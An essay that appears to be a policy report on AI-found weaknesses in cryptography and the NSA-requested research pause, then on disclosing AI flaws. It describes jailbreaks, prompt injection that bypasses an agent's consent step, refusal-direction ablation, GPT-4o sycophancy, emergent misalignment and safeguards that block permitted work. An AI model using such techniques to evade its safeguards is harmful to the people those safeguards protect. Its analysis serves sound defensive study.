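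Anderson argued that the debate should focus on whatever upsets this balance. Secrecy mostly slows attackers if the vendor's own staff do most of the testing, but it mostly slows defenders if outsiders would have done most of it. The balance also depends on owners of closed systems repairing flaws as reliably as owners of open ones.

Ciphers suit open testing better than most software. A cipher's description fits on a few pages, so a small number of experts can study all of it, and breaking a famous one can establish a researcher's career. Experts can also attack a cipher for years before anyone depends on it, when a successful attack harms nobody, though this advantage disappears once the cipher is widely used.

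### DES, AES and SIKE

The US government chose its first standard cipher for civilian use partly in secret. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the NSA advised on it, and NIST's predecessor published it as a standard in 1977. The algorithm was public, but its designers would not explain how they had chosen the tables of numbers at its core. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in the cipher.

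In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by tracking how small differences between messages pass through a cipher. It broke several other ciphers but did poorly against DES, where even their best version needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, explained that the company had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened a US advantage.

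Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. This did DES's users no harm, but designers elsewhere didn't know to defend against the technique. The Japanese company NTT published the cipher FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke it. The case shows that a cryptographic discovery can stay unpublished for a long time, though very few people outside intelligence agencies were looking for such discoveries in the 1970s.

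Public critics were wrong about the tables but right about the key. It had 56 binary digits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had argued a year earlier that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It needed at most

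2⁵⁶ / (90 × 10⁹) ≈ 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days, and it found its first key in 56 hours.

NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in an open contest that began in 1997. Fifteen designs entered, and the competitors did much of the testing by attacking one another's work. They found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST picked a design by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for top secret information, so the United States was now protecting its secrets with a foreign design that its adversaries could read. In 2011 the best known attack on the 128-bit version was still only about four times faster than trying every key.

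AES requires both sides to have the same key already. Two computers that have never been in contact need public-key cryptography to agree on one. Public-key cryptography depends on problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number, and other systems rely on a related problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve both, so in 2016 NIST opened a contest for post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard even for such a machine.

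One candidate, SIKE, grew out of work published in 2011 and had the advantage of short keys. In early July 2022, NIST kept it in the contest for another round. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The designers accepted that SIKE was insecure. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some web connections in 2019, but they had combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have needed to break both.

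Public testing found the problem before SIKE came into wide use, but it took eleven years. The attack used a theorem published in 1997, and few people who knew it had studied SIKE. AI models trained on much of the mathematical literature could make such connections more often.

### Early attempts to restrict publication

Intelligence agencies have long worried that public research would teach other countries to protect their messages or read American ones. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing privately, warned the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers doubted that they could protect students as well as they could protect a professor, so Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two students' papers himself.

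The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a telephone scrambler by a group in Seattle. After protests, it withdrew both orders within months. The Justice Department concluded that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's requests, and public research kept growing. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of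 strong encryption and again failed, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

### The lattice papers

AI companies at first followed the tradition of open publication. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published papers on lattices, which underlie most of the new post-quantum standards. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind two of those standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

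An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/10) steps for a key of size *n*, and a new one takes *n*¹⁰. At a size of 500, the old method needs about 10¹⁵ steps and the new one about 10²⁷, so the new method is useless. At a size of 2,000, the old method needs about 10⁶⁰ steps and the new one only about 10³³.

Anthropic said in an announcement, quoted in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use. Three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that structured lattices contain patterns, which AI is good at spotting. It recommends keeping alternatives ready, including methods based on hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. Ben-Sasson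 runs a company whose technology uses hash functions, but keeping alternatives ready makes sense after SIKE, whichever alternative one prefers.

Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which saw no short-term danger. Information leaked even during this short embargo. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said Anthropic had briefed him, posted a fingerprint of one paper's title on 29 November. Somebody had worked out the title from it by the next morning, and Anthropic published that evening.

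### The weaknesses nobody has described

A different set of findings caused the alarm two days later. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

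On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators to remove several methods, including some commonly used to secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies endorsed the move the same day.

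Over the following days, newspapers reported the NSA's request that AI companies pause research. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed. They were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

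The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected systems. They also did not say how much easier an attack had become or whether they had both found the same weakness. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

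Outsiders soon had clues. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. A repair like this can point to a flaw in mathematics, just as a patch can in software. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by the University of Michigan cryptographer Grubbs (2026), reports that The New York Times identified elliptic curves as an area of concern on 7 December. But the secrecy left ordinary operators with conflicting advice. The NSA suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change, while Prince warned about RSA as a whole.

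Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. The second proposal addresses a conflict of interest, since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to manage that conflict.

### Did the laboratories pause?

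Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably did pause their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, though no company has said so publicly. The claim comes from two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report of 6 December. They also said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei confirmed the request the same day but thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

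Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which announces no pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work should proceed. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, though its statement sounds like a denial.

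The evidence best fits a complete or near-complete halt in the search for new attacks. Some testing may continue, because the joint statement says in the present tense that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release.

The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding. Seeing findings first would give a code-breaking agency advance notice of flaws, which is also what critics dislike about China's 48-hour rule.

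### Why ordinary disclosure does not fit

Ordinary disclosure relies on a vendor to write the patch, but no single vendor can fix a flawed elliptic curve. Browser makers, banks, phone companies and governments have all built it into their products, and replacing it means changing both ends of a connection. So many parties would need to act that telling them all would amount to telling the public.

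The repair also takes years. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 to add post-quantum digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take "20 years or more" to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. A 90-day embargo would end before most organisations had listed the machines they needed to change.

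A late repair does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. The mathematician Michele Mosca adds the time needed to change the encryption to the time the messages must stay secret. If a ministry needs four years to change its encryption and its messages must stay secret for ten, the last message it sends under the old system must stay secret until 14 years from now. If anyone can break the old system before then, the ministry has started too late.

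Other people may find the same weaknesses in the meantime. Herr and colleagues' upper estimate for the rediscovery of software vulnerabilities is 20 per cent a year, which implies about a 59 per cent chance of rediscovery within four years (1 − 0.8⁴). Mathematical weaknesses may be harder to find than software bugs, as the long time that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret suggests. But two companies have just found such weaknesses separately, using models that competitors are trying to match.

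### The case for restriction

The best argument for a pause is that defenders already know the remedy. They have to move to the post-quantum standards whether the old systems are slightly or much weaker than expected, so a more precise attack would barely change their plans. But it would be extremely valuable to a thief, who could not steal it if nobody completed it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security.

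Kerckhoffs's principle does not contradict this. It says that a system should stay secure even when its design is published, but it does not call on everyone to race to complete an attack while billions of people still depend on the system. Reserving such work for governments also has support in industry. Grubbs reports that Brad Smith of Microsoft, who blamed the NSA after WannaCry for stockpiling flaws, proposed on 8 December that some dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories.

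Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks a pause could gain between a few months and two years. He supports letting the government decide, but warns that people will be harder to persuade to prepare because nobody will know in advance what is about to break, and that other developers will reach the same ability later anyway. Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind range from 90 days, according to one of Reuters' sources, to Mowshowitz's guess of about a year. Even a year would end long before the government's 2030 deadline, though each month would let more organisations change their systems.

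### The case for open research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though such a company gains little from publicity about broken encryption.

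Research can also persuade people to act. The NSA had urged organisations for years to prepare for quantum computers, but Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward by years, only after the AI findings. Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave consumers, companies and the government more exposed.

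Grubbs warns that restrictions would take tools away from engineers just when they need them to identify vulnerable systems and design replacements. Large companies might negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers could not. He thinks the NSA could eventually suppress independent research, which it failed to do in the 1970s. His fear is reasonable because some cryptographers now rely on frontier models, whereas in 1977 they needed little more than paper and a library. A company can cut off their access by changing its terms of use, which leaves no secrecy order for a court to review.

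Such a change happened while Grubbs was writing, when Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company says its safeguards may also block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory. It expects them to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model. But cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's users, so this figure does not show how much of their work the safeguards will block.

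The two sides disagree most about whether a rival would have to steal an attack or could find one with its own models. A pause at American companies protects everyone who has not yet changed systems if the rival would have to steal the attack, but mainly deprives defenders of warning if the rival could find it independently. Both routes are plausible, and neither the government nor the companies have published evidence on this question.

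The case for restricting attack research is much stronger for old systems that everyone is already abandoning than for their replacements. The world is about to depend on newer mathematics, and a respected candidate can fail suddenly, as SIKE did. Such a failure would do far less damage if it were found in 2027 than in 2035. The two kinds of research are hard to separate because, as Altman pointed out, attacks found while testing a new algorithm can often be adapted to older ones. Still, Anthropic's safeguards restrict the research that defenders most need, because they cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements as well as on today's standards, even for customers in its Cyber Verification Program.

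## Is a flaw in an AI model like a flaw in software?

Anthropic's safeguards against codebreaking, like most limits on what a model will do, work only until someone finds a jailbreak. People who find jailbreaks often report them as they would a software bug, and coordinators accept both kinds of report. In April 2025 CERT/CC published consecutive notes on two AI problems. The first concerned PyTorch Lightning, a free library for training models. The second, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), concerned attacks that worked on many companies' chatbots.

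### A bug and a jailbreak compared

PyTorch Lightning saves a half-trained model to a file that developers can load later. The file should contain only data, but versions up to 2.4.0 accepted a format that can also carry commands, and loading the file ran them. Anyone who loaded a stranger's file could lose control of their computer. One jailbreak put a forbidden request inside a fictional scenario, and the chatbot behaved as if it had no safety rules.

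An engineer can often trace a software flaw to specific lines of code, but not a jailbreak, because a chatbot's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) attribute such flaws to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes them hard to predict before training ends. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) came closer to locating the source of the problem in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open-weight chat models, they found a pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal, and erasing it made the models comply. This partly explains how a model refuses, but it has not given developers a way to make one refuse every time.

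The doctored file works whenever someone loads it with a vulnerable version of the software, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and its developer may change it without notice. If a jailbreak works one time in five, a tester who tries it three times has a 0.8³, or 51 per cent, chance of missing it. A useful report therefore gives the model's version and settings and the number of attempts and successes. CSET's *Securing AI* adds that published attacks on machine learning often ignored practical obstacles, such as poor lighting in front of a camera, and recommends that reports include a working exploit.

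Flaws can be harder to identify in an AI model than in software. A software library clearly should not run a stranger's commands, even if no written specification says so. AI developers publish rules for their chatbots, but someone still has to judge whether a particular chemistry answer is dangerous. Musser and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where it is hard to distinguish an attack from a person wearing sunglasses. Adam Gleave, whose non-profit FAR.AI tests models for several developers, reports that the developers listen to his findings but dispute their severity (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

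The largest difference between flaws in software and in AI models is how they are repaired. PyTorch, the software underneath PyTorch Lightning, has a safer loading mode that is meant to accept only data. In 2025 researchers found a way to run commands even in that mode. Software repairs can fail too, but engineers identified the mistake and removed it in version 2.6. A chatbot's developer can make a jailbreak work less often by training the model on examples of it or adding a filter, but attackers can reword the jailbreak.

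Retraining can also be expensive and make the model worse at ordinary tasks, as Musser and colleagues note. It can have strange side effects too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The experiment shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, though the training was not a repair. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system, and that question is still open.

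A developer can easily update a model that it hosts itself. Open-weight models are harder to fix than ordinary software. The developer cannot reach every copy, and while the owner of a vulnerable server usually wants the patch, the owner of an open-weight model may want the answers that the fix would block. That owner can keep the old version or train the refusals away.

### Three kinds of AI flaw

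Many flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs in the software or hardware around the model. In January 2024, CERT/CC published a note on graphics processors that failed to clear part of their memory between programs. Researchers at Trail of Bits had used the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the head of Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division and a colleague mentioned such leaks among the threats to AI systems when describing their AI security incident response team.

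*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. It classed 1.05 per cent (roughly 1,340) as ordinary flaws in AI software and its components, and 0.52 per cent (roughly 670) as attacks on AI itself. The CVE Program's AI working group likewise told the board in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models (CVE Program). Neither finding shows that models have few flaws, because people who find jailbreaks may not request CVE numbers for them.

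Attacks on the model itself include jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read while working for a user, who is usually the victim if the model obeys them.

Other harmful behaviour occurs without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse bad decisions, although the company's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. It could act quickly because it hosted the model and still had the previous version. Fixing the problem would have been much harder if the flattery had been present from the start.

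| | Bug around the model | Attack on the model | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Usually a few lines of code | Training as a whole | Training as a whole, sometimes one update |
| How to confirm it | Run the exploit | Measure success over many attempts | Measure frequency in ordinary use |
| Rule it breaks | Usually obvious | The developer's policy | Often disputed |
| Effect of a repair | Normally removes it | Makes it rarer or more expensive | Makes it rarer, unless an old version lacked it |
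| Who else has it | Products with the same code | Often unrelated models | Perhaps models with similar training |

### How well do defences hold?

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that check users' messages to Claude and its replies. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86 per cent succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4 per cent against one with them. The filters increased refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by about 24 per cent.

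An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is

1 − 0.956⁵⁰ ≈ 89 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches one will probably catch similar ones, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. Still, when Anthropic challenged the public in February 2025 to get answers to eight forbidden questions, four of the 339 participants succeeded on all eight. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any question.

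In January 2026, Anthropic described a version of its filters that needs less computing power. Testers had spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters. The method makes a huge number of attempts and learns from which ones the filter blocks, so a company that looks for patterns across requests has a good chance of noticing it.

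The institute's earlier tests suggest that defences are worth having even though they fail. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding one that worked for requests about biological weapons took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

Academic defences have done worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. These attackers had more freedom than a customer whose account a company can close,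 so the figure is too pessimistic for a well-monitored service. But it does show that a defence's score against old attacks is a poor guide to how it will do against new ones.

### How far do attacks transfer?

In the classic experiment on transfer, published in 2023 as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open-weight models to compute strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The strings also transferred to other models, but very unevenly, working on up to 66 per cent of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and only about 2 per cent of those to Claude 2.

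Later contests tested agents, models that can use tools and act for their users. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report on a contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

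*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models using only planted instructions. The attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5 per cent against the least resistant. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Because prizes attract skilled attackers, these rates are a poor measure of everyday misuse, but vendors have to plan for skilled attackers anyway.

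The jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note worked in almost the same form on different services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. This is only one case, but it shows how a jailbreak that transfers between services complicates disclosure. If the finder tells only one company, the others' users remain exposed, but telling them all means managing a wide embargo, as with Spectre and Meltdown. By contrast, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published three months earlier, described a jailbreak in a single product, with one obvious vendor to contact.

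Sometimes no vendor is responsible for a flaw. In 2020 CERT/CC published a note on a weakness shared by every image classifier and similar model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Its disclosure guide discusses the case under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?" (CERT/CC). The weak elliptic curves have no responsible vendor either, though cryptographers at least have replacements ready.

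### Is AI security part of cybersecurity?

Jim Dempsey, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Grotto of Stanford University argue in the working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that AI models are software, so their weaknesses are largely a subset of computer vulnerabilities and existing disclosure programmes should cover them. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dempsey also cites an argument by Grotto and others that governments should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise". But Dempsey recommends that policies name AI explicitly for now, because people may otherwise assume that they exclude it.

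In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (2023), Dempsey qualified his earlier view, writing that flaws in AI may resemble algorithmic bias more than software bugs, so security teams should learn from people who study bias. He still opposed separate institutions for AI security. Musser and colleagues, whose report Dempsey signed, similarly recommended experimenting with extending existing processes. They expected companies to keep more systems running with known flaws and to rely more on limiting the damage.

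Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reply that adapting existing cybersecurity processes to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". They give seven reasons, some much stronger than others.

Anyone with an account can test a jailbreak, even though AI companies keep their models and training data confidential. Outsiders have found flaws in Windows for decades in the same way, by testing the finished product, although Microsoft keeps most of the source code confidential. The objection that secrecy prevents outsiders from easily sharing or reproducing a flaw is stronger when an attacker has tampered with the training data, because the evidence is then in material that only the developer can see.

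They also argue that nearly every model is open to the same known kinds of attack, so reports should record which attacks people actually use. Cybersecurity already keeps a list of exploited vulnerabilities for software. A general warning about jailbreaks is no substitute for a report that a particular one works, just as programmers who knew about overlong inputs still had to find the programs that failed to check for them.

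The number of possible attacks is a more serious problem. A software bug is a single fault to fix, but a model may fail on countless inputs. A process that brings together engineers, lawyers and press officers for each report could not keep up. Bieringer and colleagues therefore want reports that are easy to file and machine-readable, though more detailed than a CVE record. Threat-sharing bodies already exchange millions of machine-readable indicators, so the number of attacks is a reason not to handle each bad input like a CVE entry, but not a reason to avoid borrowing from cybersecurity.

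A flaw in an AI model can also be harder to trace than a flaw in other software. A bad output may come from the training data, from reused model weights or from code, and nobody may be able to prove which. This makes it harder to decide who should pay for a repair, although the company that sells the product can often limit the harm without settling the matter. The severity of a flaw also depends on how the model is used. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but matters little at a supermarket checkout. This differs from other software only in degree, since Log4j was inside thousands of different products and severity scores for software have long accounted poorly for context.

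Their point that the line between AI attacks and ordinary hacking is blurred weakens their own conclusion. A thief can steal a model by copying the file or by asking the model enough questions to train an imitation. The victim may not know which happened, and with a single reporting system they can ask for help without deciding first.

The best of the seven reasons is that defences are immature. An embargo is useful because the vendor can produce a fix before it ends. If the vendor can only make an attack less likely to work, nobody can say when publication becomes safe. The experiments since 2025 support this objection, although some hardware flaws, such as Spectre, have the same problem. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that developers have time to prepare and can all use the inputs in the next round of training.

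That proposal would change the last step of coordinated disclosure and keep the private report, the triage and the coordinator. They also suggest lists of a model's components, based on those for software, and an independent body to receive reports. CERT/CC has found that many difficulties it first noticed with internet-connected devices also affect AI and other new kinds of networked systems. "Doomed to fail" is therefore too strong a description of most of the process, though it is fair for a fixed deadline that assumes a patch.

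### When does an AI flaw get a CVE number?

Some machine-learning failures already have CVE numbers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, and later ones for prompt injection in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, prohibit a numbering authority from accepting or refusing a flaw solely because it involves AI. A flaw can get a number even if no fix exists, but it must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access, and its record must name at least one product.

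Prompt injection flaws often qualify for a vulnerability number. One number identifies a flaw in GitLab, a code-management service, that let attackers use planted instructions to read private discussions (CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*). Another, issued in August 2026, identifies a flaw in an Amazon toolkit for agents that let a crafted prompt bypass the step that asks a person for consent and then run code on the computer (GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*). Both records list corrected versions. The vendors could repair these products without making any model immune to malicious instructions, for instance by preventing a model from switching off the consent step.

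A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is a borderline case. The rules do not mention jailbreaks, but they advise against assigning numbers to ways round an "inherently imperfect" defence, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. A developer could easily describe safety training as an imperfect defence. But a jailbreak does violate the developer's policy, and an authority that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number. If the developer is a numbering authority, it normally gets the first chance to decide, though others can dispute its decision.

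Jailbreaks that work on more than one AI model are awkward to count. Products with the same vulnerable code share one CVE number, while products with different code should get separate numbers. A jailbreak that worked on eight unrelated chatbots could therefore need eight numbers, if each case qualified. CERT/CC, by contrast, covered two jailbreaks and many services in a single note.

GPT-4o's flattery fits the vulnerability disclosure system worst, because it involved no attacker and gave nobody access to anything. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for flaws like this, which would follow the steps of coordinated disclosure without requiring a security breach.

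## Where can someone report a flaw in an AI system?

Suppose a biologist finds a way of phrasing requests that makes chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. She wants to tell all four companies before someone with worse intentions finds the same jailbreak, but she has to work out a different way to report it to each one. If she had found a vulnerability in a mail server, she could write to the maintainer's security address or ask CERT/CC for help.

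Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers ordinary security flaws and excludes jailbreaks, which the company asks people to email to its user safety team. Anthropic's bug bounty rules, published in May 2026, give a different address. The company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats. OpenAI has a general form for reporting bad content and a private bounty that people can apply to join.

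The other two companies, Google and SpaceXAI, offer less. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, tried the reporting tools in Google's products, which let a user mark a reply as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. The user gets no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI provides an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

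Gleave and Barton-Cooper conclude that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly to developers. This is overstated for Anthropic, which has a form and two addresses for reports, although their existence does not oblige the company to act. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger could help to prove negligence. This is possible, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a safety team having too few staff to respond.

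### What vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers checked company websites and bounty platforms and used search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned flaws specific to AI. They then counted how often these policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

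| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of AI flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but they are much less willing to accept reports of flaws in what a model says. The numbers are small, however, because only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks. A vendor may still accept reports of AI flaws if its policy does not mention them. The policy of Cursor, a code editor, does not mention AI, but the company has fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

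Of the vendors that excluded some AI flaws, eight wanted a demonstrable security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five objected that such flaws were hard to reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI told researchers in 2024 that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs" that it could fix directly.

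Google's point about the user's own session is reasonable for a chatbot that swears on request, but not for the biologist's jailbreak, which endangers people who aren't using the chatbot. Unreliable reproduction is also manageable. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts prompt injection attacks if they work at least half the time, though it excludes jailbreaks.

Because jailbreaks are hard to fix, a developer has some reason not to pay for every one reported, but less reason to refuse the reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Attackers may find new wordings, but the developer needs the examples to block even the old ones.

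Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving AI vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident records come largely from the news, which probably exaggerates how common these problems are, but the gap is wide. The researchers recommend separate reporting channels for these problems and better sharing of data with outside researchers, but they do not ask vendors to include the problems in their bounty programmes.

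### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters and extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply, and those accepted receive a set of test questions and free access to a version of the model with the current filters. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic judges by an internal scoring guide.

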